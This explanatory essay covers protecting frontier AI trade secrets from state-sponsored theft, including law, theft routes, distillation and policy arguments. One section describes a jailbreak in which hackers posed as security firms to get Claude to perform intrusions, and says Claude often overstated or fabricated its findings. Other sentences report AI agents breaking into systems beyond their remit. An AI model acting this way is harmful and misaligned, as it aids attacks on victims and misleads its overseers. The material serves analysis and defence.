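# Protecting AI trade secrets from state-sponsored theft

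## What counts as an AI trade secret and who tries to steal one

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have many. Some are large files, such as finished models that Anthropic, Google or OpenAI have not yet released. Others are methods that a researcher could explain in a short conversation. Competitors want these secrets, and so do foreign governments, which can send their own spies, pay others to steal, or ignore theft by companies on their territory. Much of the public record consists of US prosecutions and US government statements about theft for China's benefit, so it shows less about other thieves and victims.

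### The legal test

Under the definition in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify, in whatever form the owner keeps it. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, breaks the test into three parts:

- The information is actually secret. People who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.
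- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- The information has economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret.

To be a trade secret, information must be unknown to other people who could use it. Until 2016, the test was whether "the public" knew the information. Congress then replaced "the public" with "another person who can obtain economic value" from it. A training technique that every leading AI laboratory already uses is therefore not a trade secret, even if no one outside those laboratories has heard of it.

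What counts as a reasonable measure depends on the circumstances. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Trade Secrets Law in the United States* (2023) gives nondisclosure agreements, secure networks and limiting access to people who need to know as examples. US prosecutors must prove that the owner took reasonable measures, so a case may fail if the company skipped them. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the secret had never been disclosed anywhere. The TRIPS agreement, which binds members of the World Trade Organization, contains a similar test.

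Legality also depends on how the other party got the information. Theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breaking a duty of secrecy are "improper means". Reverse engineering a product and deriving the same idea independently are both lawful.

Unlike a trade secret, a patent requires the inventor to publish the invention in enough detail for others to reproduce it, in return for a monopoly of about 20 years. The US patent office's guide, *Trade secrets*, describes the choice between the two as a business decision: a patent can hold even against someone who makes the same discovery independently, while a trade secret can last indefinitely. The drawback of patenting a training method is that the patent binds only in the countries that grant it, while people everywhere can read the published method.

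Disclosure ends a trade secret for good. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data, the US Supreme Court explained that an owner who reveals a secret to people with no duty to keep it loses the property right. The definition implies the same result when a thief publishes the secret. The owner can still sue the thief, but once competitors generally know the information, it no longer has value from being secret, and a court cannot restore that secrecy.

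In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. According to VentureBeat (2026), a 59.8-megabyte debugging file was in a public software package, and within hours people had copied about 512,000 lines of code across the code-sharing site GitHub. Lawyers could argue over which parts were still legally protected, but Anthropic had no practical way to recall the copies.

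### Making and selling a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer starts with an architecture, the structure of the model's calculation, which contains a vast quantity of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the developer runs text and other data through the model on thousands of specialised chips and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. After further training, for example to make the model better at following instructions, the developer has a file containing the final weights.

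Training an advanced AI model is expensive. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since surpassed by newer models. Running a finished model was cheap by comparison. RAND estimated that it cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training but still needs chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, though RAND noted that the structure of the weights might reveal the architecture.

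Most customers never have access to the weights. They send requests through an application programming interface (API) and pay for the answers, while the developer runs the model on chips it controls. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. These open-weight models can still be valuable, but there is no longer any point in guarding a copy.

### Four kinds of secret

A model's weights concentrate the most value in one place. RAND estimated that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes (a laptop's drive holds roughly one) and expected them to grow. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

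Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for designing or training models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes secrets ranging from a tuning trick that fits in a few sentences to a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. The study found no strong link between a secret's value and how easy it is to defend. The core idea of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, is compact enough that it could have leaked in an overheard phone call before Google researchers published it.

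A stolen method is valuable in a different way from a stolen model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's preferences between answers to train a model. A thief who obtained it before publication would not have had a working model, but could have used it to improve every language model trained afterwards. To benefit in this way, a thief must already have chips, data and capable engineers. A thief without them might have to sell the method instead. The method also loses its value when somebody else discovers it independently, which takes weeks for some methods and years for others.

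Trade secret law is hard to apply to secrets this small. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, trade secrets can include facts that an employee memorises at work, but not the skills and talents the employee develops there. A researcher who moves to a competitor brings both.

Code and chip designs usually contain more data than an idea but far less than a set of model weights. The leaked Claude Code source had around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files (Nolan, 2026), which would fit on a cheap memory stick. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted in 2026, stole material that included information on Google's AI chips. Engineering files are also easy to carry in bulk. In 2014, General Electric's security staff learned that an engineer, Xiaoqing Zheng, had copied 19,020 files to a thumb drive (Tromblay, 2025, *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*).

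Data and plans vary most in size. RAND repeated a rumour that GPT-4's training data came to more than 10 terabytes. Developers scrape or buy much of their training data, so they rarely control it exclusively, although a novel compilation of public information can be a trade secret. Data that a developer commissions is more sensitive, because it can reveal how the developer trains its models. In spring 2026 hackers breached Mercor, a start-up that supplies such data to AI laboratories. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) carried reports that the breach may have exposed training methods. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* said that a criminal group claimed to have taken more than 4 terabytes, but that Mercor had not confirmed the figure. A plan can be as small as one document. Days before the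 Claude Code leak, Anthropic had left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft blog post about Mythos, a powerful model it had not yet announced.

The larger a stolen secret is, the more time and traffic the theft needs. At 100 megabits per second, a terabyte takes about 22 hours to transfer. The Claude Code file takes about five seconds, and a secret that fits in a sentence can be stolen without a connection. RAND therefore considered the size of model weights an advantage for defenders, who can watch for such a large transfer or block it.

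Large file size offers only limited protection. At 10 gigabits per second, the same terabyte can be transferred in under 15 minutes, and published compression methods can shrink a model's weights with tolerable loss of quality. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that algorithmic secrets have no natural "size defense," and that protecting a few obvious files may not be enough.

### Three routes out

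Most people picture trade secret theft as a network intrusion. In 2009 a Google employee clicked a link in a message and let in the hackers behind Operation Aurora, who took portions of Google's source code and targeted several dozen other companies. Attackers can also get in through a supplier. Those who reached Mercor had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that many developers use.

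Tromblay judges that insiders, people who misuse legitimate access from their employer, do the most damage. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human and organisational weaknesses as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability to exploit. Some insiders leave with files on their last day, while others stay for decades. Dongfan Chung, an engineer at Rockwell and then Boeing, offered his help to a Chinese institute in 1979, and when the FBI searched his house in 2006, it found more than 250,000 pages of company documents.

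Recruitment has since moved online. The law firm Steptoe, summarising remarks by the FBI's counterintelligence chief, describes fake consultancies that commission a harmless research paper and then ask for proprietary material. Some foreign operatives get hired for remote jobs under stolen American identities. Insiders and hackers also work together. In a case US prosecutors brought in 2017, Chinese intelligence officers gave malware to an employee of a French aerospace company in Suzhou, who put it on the company's computers with a USB stick.

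Someone with paid access to a model can extract some of its ability without breaking in to steal the weights or code. A customer, or someone posing as one, sends the model huge numbers of requests, collects the answers and trains another model on them. This is called distillation, and it is a standard technique when the developer permits it. It is debatable whether extraction of this kind is trade secret theft. The developer sold the answers, and reverse engineering is lawful, but a buyer who lies about who they are may be guilty of misrepresentation. In a 2026 joint advisory on distillation campaigns, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extraction on a massive scale.

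### Degrees of state involvement

Any of these routes can serve a government, a company or a lone opportunist. In *Beyond Attribution*, Healey (2012) proposed a spectrum of state responsibility for cyber attacks. It runs from "state-prohibited" to "state-integrated", the terms highlighted in TaoSecurity's *Spectrum of State Responsibility* (2012). For trade secret theft, five degrees of responsibility cover most cases. The distillation case below comes from the US agencies' advisory and the others from Tromblay.

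| What the state does | Example | State-sponsored? |
|---|---|---|
| Steals through its own agency | In 2014 US prosecutors charged five officers of the Chinese army's Unit 61398 with hacking Westinghouse, Alcoa and other companies | Yes |
| Hires or directs a contractor | In 2025 Italy arrested Xu Zewei, who allegedly hacked for China's Ministry of State Security while working for a Shanghai technology company | Yes |
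| Rewards the thief afterwards | Xiaorong You stole coating formulas from Coca-Cola and others; she and her Chinese partner company received millions of dollars in Chinese grants | Depends on what the state offered, and when |
| Knows and tolerates | Six Chinese AI companies extracted capabilities from US models, "likely with Chinese government awareness" | No |
| Plays no known part | Mo Hailong, a director of a Chinese agricultural company, conspired to steal corn seed secrets from DuPont and Monsanto | No |

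Theft is state-sponsored when a government carries it out, orders it or pays for it. Rewards are harder to classify. You's partner had agreed to arrange awards for her from the Thousand Talents Program, a state scheme for recruiting scientists, before she handed over the secrets, which makes the money look like payment. A grant to a returning expert is closer to tolerance if no official asked about the expert's methods. A person's relationship with the state can also change. Chung began as a volunteer and later answered requests from Chinese state aerospace companies.

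Writers often use the label "state-sponsored" more broadly than this, and the law encourages them to. US law defines economic espionage as stealing a trade secret while "intending or knowing" that the theft will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. A "foreign instrumentality" can be any firm or association that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. A conviction therefore depends on what the thief intended or knew, and does not show that any official ordered the theft or even knew of it.

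Tromblay describes an approach that "leverages the whole of society", including companies and students. He has grounds for suspicion, since China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist with intelligence work. But the power to compel help is weak evidence that the state used it in a particular case. His account of the corn seed thefts names company executives but no state agency. The destination of stolen data is also weak evidence of state involvement. In the Night Dragon intrusions into US oil companies, data from at least one victim went to China, but the government's exact role remained unknown.

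Healey would answer that "who is to blame?" can matter more to policymakers than "who did it?", and that states should bear responsibility for major attacks from their territory. This is a reasonable basis for diplomatic pressure, including on governments that merely look away, but tolerating an attack is still different from sponsoring it. The think tank interface builds on Healey's spectrum but counts operations as "state-backed" only if the state at least encourages them, which excludes those it tolerates. The difference matters to a company deciding what to defend against, because an intelligence service can combine hackers with recruited employees and wait for years, while a competitor buying access through resellers may have only its accounts and its budget.

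## Deciding whether AI secrets are a national security matter

A company can decide for itself how much to spend on keeping secrets from its competitors. Governments have a reason to step in if a theft would also harm people outside the company and if their help would make it less likely. Most writers who want AI secrets to be a national security priority rely on an argument with four premises:

1. AI secrets give whoever holds them military or economic power.
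2. Foreign states will try to take them.
3. Companies acting alone will protect them too little.
4. Governments can improve the protection at an acceptable cost.

The conclusion depends on all four claims. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defends each of them in the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), in which he predicts that AI will soon decide military competition between states. Others concentrate on part of the argument. Covino and Delaney, in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* (2025), write mainly about the power that unreleased models would give China. In May 2025 Ben Jensen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described China's methods of theft to a US House subcommittee in *Protecting Our Edge*. Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told the same subcommittee that the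 government has a "critical national security interest" in protecting these secrets. In the Foreign Affairs article *America's Endangered AI* (2026), Heiding and Inglis blame Silicon Valley for putting speed before security.

All of them concern American secrets and mostly Chinese thieves. A government elsewhere would have to make its own assessment, because the value of a secret depends on who steals it. For the United States, the case for treating AI secrets as a national security matter is strong for unreleased models with military uses and for recent training methods, but weak for a model if anyone will be able to download an equally capable one a few months later.

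### What a stolen model is worth

A thief who gets a model's weights can avoid the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars needed to train it, as Toner (2026) explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. The thief can also modify the model. Covino and Delaney expect a stolen model to help Chinese hackers write malware that evades detection and find software flaws that nobody else knows about. They think China's military would probably use stolen models too, since it already uses American open-weight ones.

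A thief still needs chips to run the model. US firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10 per cent, according to Colin Kahl's *The Myth of the AI Race*, also in Foreign Affairs. If Chinese firms used all their chips to run one stolen model, they could do about a seventh as much work with it as US firms could. That would handicap a company serving millions of customers, but it matters much less to a military hacking unit, which needs far fewer copies of the model. Covino and Delaney also describe a way to stretch a small supply of chips, which they call "take and transfer". The thief uses the stolen model to train smaller ones that need less computing power.

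Experts disagree about how limited China's supply of chips is. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his 2026 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei may produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity that year as the United States. Jensen thinks export controls on chips are futile because Chinese firms get around them through intermediaries and foreign subsidiaries. If he is right, China could do more with stolen weights, which would strengthen the case for guarding them.

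Stolen models also lose their advantage as open-weight models catch up. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. Someone who steals a model that is already on sale therefore gains less than a year over someone who waits for a free equivalent. Stealing it before release adds a little more time. For example, if open-weight models are ten months behind and the theft happens three months before release, the thief has the model 13 months before a free equivalent is available.

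If a thief could have trained the model itself, the cost of training is a reasonable upper limit on what the weights are worth to it, and their value falls as free equivalents appear. A state that could not train such a model, however much it spent, might value the weights far more.

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that stealing GPT-4 would not do much for China. He most feared the theft of a later model that could do AI research by itself. A country that had fallen behind could use it to build better models, and any American lead would vanish. Such a theft is less remote now than it was then. Toner told the Senate that AI companies increasingly use their own models, some of them unreleased, to automate their work. But the thief would need chips to run the stolen model and more chips to test its ideas, so the original owner could use its larger supply of chips to pull ahead again.

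### What a stolen method is worth

Suppose a new technique, simple enough to describe in a few sentences, lets a developer train an equally good model with a third of the computation. Anyone who steals it can do the training work of three chips with each chip they have. A thief with 1,000 chips gains the equivalent of 2,000 more, while a thief with 100,000 gains the equivalent of 200,000 more, so the technique is worth a hundred times as much to the second thief.

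According to Kahl's figures, US firms have about seven times the computing power of Chinese firms. If every US firm has the technique and no Chinese firm does, the American advantage in training rises to 21 to 1 (assuming both sides use the same share of their chips for training). If the Chinese firms steal it, the advantage falls back to 7 to 1.

Aschenbrenner estimates that better methods make AI training about half an order of magnitude, or 3.2 times, more efficient each year. He guesses that US export controls roughly triple the cost of computing for Chinese labs. If both figures are right, leaking one year's improvements to those labs would cancel the effect of the export controls, and leaking two years' improvements would help them as much as having ten times the computing power.

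These estimates assume that the thief would not soon have found the methods anyway. If the thief would have discovered a method independently two months later, stealing it helps for those two months and adds little afterwards.

By early 2026, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were less than a year behind those of American labs. Aschenbrenner had expected American labs to be years ahead of China if they could keep their methods secret. Benchmark scores do not show whether those methods leaked, or whether Chinese developers found their own or learned from the outputs of American models.

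### What thieves have already taken

States will probably try to steal AI secrets, since they have stolen secrets from other industries. Heiding and Inglis cite researchers at Harvard and Berkeley who catalogued more than 300 severe incidents of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024. They add that the United States failed to protect its assets in every one, but this is to be expected of a list of thefts, which does not show how many attempts failed.

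Heiding and Inglis's best example is American Superconductor. In 2011 the Chinese company Sinovel stole its software for controlling wind turbines, and American Superconductor lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and stock value. Sinovel later sold turbines containing the stolen software in the United States. They say that Beijing directs such thefts, but give no evidence that it ordered this one. Their other example, the Canadian company Nortel, is weaker. Chinese hackers broke into its systems in 2004 and it went bankrupt in 2009, but it had also been through an accounting scandal.

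In Jensen's example, the Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, won more than $800 million from Xtal, a Silicon Valley start-up founded by a former ASML engineer, for stealing trade secrets. The Chinese government nevertheless rewarded a linked company in China by endorsing it under the "little giants" programme.

More recently, the security company CrowdStrike attributed over 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions at technology companies to hackers linked to China, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026). CrowdStrike sells protection against such intrusions and can count only those that are detected.

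Several thefts and breaches at AI companies are public:

- **OpenAI, 2023.** An intruder got into the company's internal forum and took details of how it develops its technology. The public found out in July 2024, from the New York Times. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* carried a warning that a state could have broken in just as easily, which is different from evidence that one did.
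- **Google, 2022 to 2023.** Linwei Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material while secretly building a business in China.
- **Microsoft.** Russian state hackers stole executives' emails. Microsoft also hosts government emails, and the hackers took some of those.
- **Anthropic, 2026.** Outsiders gained the use of Mythos, a model to which Anthropic had restricted access. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, they guessed its online location with the help of information from the Mercor breach. They could use the model, but nothing suggests that they took its weights.

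In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, over an audio recorder hidden in an executive conference room where meetings often covered unpublished research and product plans. The device was in a USB port behind a television, concealed in toilet paper, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Staff found it about two days after it was installed. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, 2026).

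It is not clear whether a state was involved. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege the engineer had been in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought his wife and son's tickets out of the country. But he is charged with illegal interception, and the government had not said whether he acted alone or for a foreign government, according to the Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

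None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, and none has come to light in the year since. (The leaks of Meta and Mistral models that RAND counted came from copies the companies had already given to outsiders.)

This silence is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice. Companies can miss even large events on their own systems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that AI systems it was testing had hacked three outside companies earlier in the year without anyone detecting it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company* (2026). A company that does notice may keep quiet. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that no rule required AI developers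 to disclose such incidents publicly.

The lack of public reports that a state has stolen a frontier model should only slightly lower an estimate that it has happened, as a calculation with invented figures shows. An analyst starts out thinking there is a 40 per cent chance of such a theft, and believes that 30 per cent of such thefts would have become public by now. Having heard of none, the analyst should lower the estimate to about 32 per cent. The lack of reports is not evidence of theft either. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's assumption that China gets "nightly downloads" of all American AI research, but nothing public confirms it.

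### Why companies protect too little

A company bears only part of the damage from a theft. It loses sales and the advantage it paid for, but others are harmed when foreign hackers use its stolen model against a hospital, or when its country loses a military lead. If it considers only its own losses, it will turn down some security measures that are worthwhile for society.

The figures in this example are invented. A security measure costs $300 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a theft by five percentage points. A theft would cost the company $4 billion and the public another $20 billion.

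| | Company | Society, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a theft | $4 billion | $24 billion |
| Expected loss avoided each year (5% of that) | $200 million | $1.2 billion |
| Cost of the measure | $300 million | $300 million |
| Net gain | −$100 million | $900 million |

The company declines the measure, and society misses out on a net gain of $900 million a year. A subsidy of just over $100 million a year would change the company's decision.

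The result does not depend on exact figures. The measure would still be worthwhile for society if it reduced the chance of theft by 1.25 percentage points instead of five, or if the public's loss were $2 billion instead of $20 billion. The company would buy the measure without help if its own loss were above $6 billion. The five-point reduction is the hardest figure to estimate, because nobody has a reliable count of attempted or successful thefts.

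Competition makes AI labs more reluctant to protect their secrets. Aschenbrenner imagines security measures that slow research by 10 per cent. A lab that adopts them alone falls behind its American rivals. If every American lab adopted them, the country would make 90 per cent as much progress and keep it all as an advantage over China. Without them, he assumes, China would steal everything instantly, leaving no advantage. That assumption is extreme, but the argument also works if China stole less.

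Opponents of regulation reply that companies already have strong incentives to keep their technology out of China's hands. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) describes this view and rejects it. Aschenbrenner offers some evidence for it, describing quantitative trading firms that keep their secrets even though their staff could give away the firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation. But a trading firm has good reason to pay for protection because it bears almost all of the loss if its methods leak, whereas an AI company bears a smaller share.

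AI companies have shown signs of weak security. Aschenbrenner reported in 2024 that Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any lab, rated itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. Five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) said some OpenAI staff were raising security concerns before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own AI agents broke into its internal systems in 2026 and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials.

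Carelessness could explain some of this as well as incentives. The companies also do some things well. OpenAI found the recorder quickly and traced it to an employee, and Anthropic reportedly requires several employees to approve access to its most sensitive weights.

The law also hinders companies' security efforts in ways that more spending would not fix. Toner told the Senate that company lawyers advise limiting the exchange of information about attacks, for fear of antitrust liability. State employment law may also discourage companies from vetting and monitoring staff intensively.

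### What a government can add, and at what cost

Governments have resources that companies cannot buy, such as classified intelligence about attackers and the legal authority to investigate them. Feith argues that no private company can match the capabilities of a hostile state. Aschenbrenner goes further and cites an unnamed security expert, who thought that China could probably still steal the weights after a private crash programme if it made this its top priority. The expert thought that only something like a government project could reduce the chance of theft to single digits. A single anonymous estimate is weak evidence for starting such a project.

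Government protection can also fail. Aschenbrenner's own list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government, and Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. Government help may not be available yet, either. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US counterintelligence had not kept up with China's efforts. The White House had told national security agencies to help protect advanced AI, but it had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum research, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

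The burden depends on how far the government goes. Warning a company about a particular group of hackers imposes little. At the other extreme, Aschenbrenner wants data centres with no outside connection, researchers working in secure rooms, and limits on their freedom to leave. Arnold, who has written extensively about the harms of government secrecy, proposes a middle course in which low-risk models stay unregulated and only the most dangerous get something close to military security.

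According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some security improvements should be fairly quick, but securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years. A government that waits until a model is clearly dangerous will be too late to protect it with these slower measures. This is a good reason to start early on the slow measures that would be useful anyway, but a weaker reason to impose the most disruptive ones now.

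### Openness, talent and the risk of a race

Many AI ideas spread without theft, because scientists publish papers and researchers take methods with them when they change jobs. Chinese developers also give models away, and researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) say this is closing the gap with the United States. A government that tried to guard every method for years would therefore waste most of its effort.

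Short delays are easier to achieve and can still be valuable. Leading labs had largely stopped publishing their advances by 2024, and Aschenbrenner guesses that only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of any one breakthrough. Model weights are easier to contain than ideas because nobody can memorise them, and a new model only needs guarding until equally capable models are freely available.

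China's progress also owes a lot to its own researchers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. Toner warns against making policy as if Chinese advances came only from theft. China would remain a strong competitor even if security were perfect, and governments should not promise otherwise. Theft is still harmful, because strong researchers with plenty of chips can do the most with a stolen method.

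Secrecy can slow science. Physicists argued about it in 1939, when Leo Szilard wanted to keep research on nuclear fission from the Nazis and Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. Szilard's side won. In 1940 Enrico Fermi withheld measurements suggesting that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, relying on a faulty measurement, turned to heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner uses this history to argue for secrecy in AI.

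Fission is an imperfect comparison because the public already uses AI products, and outsiders need information to judge whether those products are safe. Toner proposes separating this information from the secrets of how models are built. Safety test results, a company's reasons for thinking its precautions are sufficient, and whistleblowers' reports rarely reveal those secrets. A government can protect training methods while requiring companies to disclose what their models can do, and it needs those disclosures to decide which models deserve protection.

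Mistakes in how a government treats foreign researchers may do the most harm. LexBlog's *The High Stakes Game of AI Trade Secrets and Congress's Next Move* (2025) reports that Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked at the 2025 House hearing what new rules would achieve if the United States failed to attract and keep foreign talent. The following year, Toner called for a "scalpel" to pick out individuals who should not see sensitive secrets, and rejected broad measures against immigrants. Excluding people by nationality could send skilled researchers, and everything they remember, to the competitors a government is worried about.

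Treating AI as a security asset may also speed up an arms race. Kahl criticises the idea of a contest with a single finish line and argues that neither the United States nor China can achieve true dominance. In an exchange that CSET published, Toner told a senator that, as things stand, AI itself would win such a race rather than either country. Officials tend to link security with winning the race. When prosecutors announced the OpenAI recorder case, the Director of National Intelligence said the case underscored why winning the global race in "super intelligence", the US government's newer term for AI, was a national security matter.

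But theft can speed up a race too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that stolen weights could erase years of advantage and make racing worse. It also suggests that hardware that secures weights could help countries verify each other's promises about how they use AI. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one or two years gives the leader time to make powerful AI safe, while a lead of one or two months does not. Protecting secrets preserves the lead but doesn't ensure that the leader uses any of that time for safety, so a government that wants this will have to ask for it separately.

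## Judging whether state hackers will use advanced AI first

Intelligence services can break into company networks without AI. Defenders of an AI company also need to know whether new models will help those services more than they help their targets, and how soon. One argument, which might be called the early-adopter argument, is that states adopt new hacking tools before defenders do, so each new generation of AI gives state hackers a temporary advantage.

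The evidence partly supports the claim that state hackers will use advanced AI first. They use publicly available AI soon after its release, and sooner than most of their targets do. But criminals use the same tools at about the same time, and the developers of the strongest models, and sometimes a few chosen defenders, get access to them before anyone else.

### The argument in steps

1. States have money, skilled staff and patience, so they can afford to work out what a new model is good for.
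2. Their hackers face little legal risk and can tolerate failed attempts.
3. Defenders must test and approve a new tool before they let it act on systems that a business depends on.
4. States can therefore attack with a new model before their targets can defend with it.

The conclusion also assumes that states can get the model about as early as defenders can. The argument often comes with the claim that a state can use a stolen model for hacking, which makes the next theft easier.

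Dave Chismon, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has made a good case for the third premise. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his argument that automated tools do well at attacks because an attack either works or fails, which gives them a clear signal. Defensive work often has no clear sign of success, and it happens on live systems, where a bad patch can take down the company's remote access or a new firewall rule can stop part of the business. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it.

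These reasons apply to AI that changes live systems by itself. Defenders can move much faster when they use AI to look for flaws in code, summarise threat reports or investigate an intrusion, because a mistake in that work mostly wastes time. Software makers have already sped up this way. In November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But other organisations still have to install such patches on their live systems, where Chismon's delay applies again.

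The second premise is mostly sound. US prosecutors can charge a Chinese officer who stays in China but cannot easily arrest one. Contractors who travel are at greater risk of arrest, as Xu Zewei's arrest in Italy showed. The first premise is also true, but it supports the conclusion only if using AI well takes a lot of money and skill, which is becoming less true.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

The most detailed public account of state hackers using AI is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and judges to be Chinese state-sponsored. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The group had used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful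 intrusions.

The hackers built software that divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to copies of Claude. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude then surveyed networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and gave approval at a few points, such as before Claude attacked a network it had surveyed and before it took data out.

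In one attack sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. At the midpoints of those ranges, two and a half hours and six minutes, one operator could run 25 such attacks at once.

That figure is too generous because it omits the time the operators needed to check Claude's claims. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

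Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* notes that some outside researchers also questioned how effective the campaign was, given these errors, and that others wanted Anthropic to share more detail, such as sample prompts. Anthropic's report gives no evidence for its attribution to China. Some commentary exaggerated the campaign. CFR's *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* says the AI agents were "executing thousands of actions per second", whereas Anthropic reported thousands of requests at the peak and a rate of several operations per second.

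If Anthropic's attribution is right, the case supports the second premise. The group was willing to try a new method on about 30 targets at the risk of failing against most of them and losing its accounts, both of which happened. The case also fits how Chinese hacking works. Just Security describes a large ecosystem of state-affiliated groups that operate much like businesses, breaking in widely and selling what they find to government and commercial customers. These groups therefore have the same reasons to automate as other businesses.

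The case supports the first premise less strongly. GTG-1002 relied mostly on free, open-source hacking tools and on a model that anyone could pay to use. Claude did work that would otherwise have needed a team of experienced hackers, which a state has and a small criminal gang does not. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups with fewer resources may now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. The state kept some advantage because someone competent had to catch the model's errors, but this advantage shrinks as models become more reliable.

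Hacking through an American company's model is also an odd choice for a spy, because the company can see every request. In this case, the company noticed the group and cut it off. A more careful intelligence service would run an open-weight model on its own chips, where no developer could watch. The cases that become public therefore probably don't show the best that states can do.

### Whether criminals lag behind

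The NCSC's reports show little sign that criminals take up AI methods noticeably later than states, as they would if a state's resources gave it a long head start. In January 2024 the NCSC judged that every type of attacker, state or non-state, skilled or less skilled, was already using AI to some degree, mainly to study targets and deceive people. In its 2026 annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency thought AI was unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase their speed, efficiency and scale.

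The clearest evidence came in November 2026, when the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers used software frameworks designed for authorised security testing, which let AI agents carry out an attack. They combined these frameworks with cheap open-weight models or with closed models accessed through illegal resellers. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one such framework, Artex.

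The AI agents exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker lacked. Their advantages were speed, persistence and lower cost. An agent can find a forgotten access key in minutes that people might have overlooked for years. The NCSC also found these frameworks noisy and easy to detect, though it warned that later ones might be stealthier.

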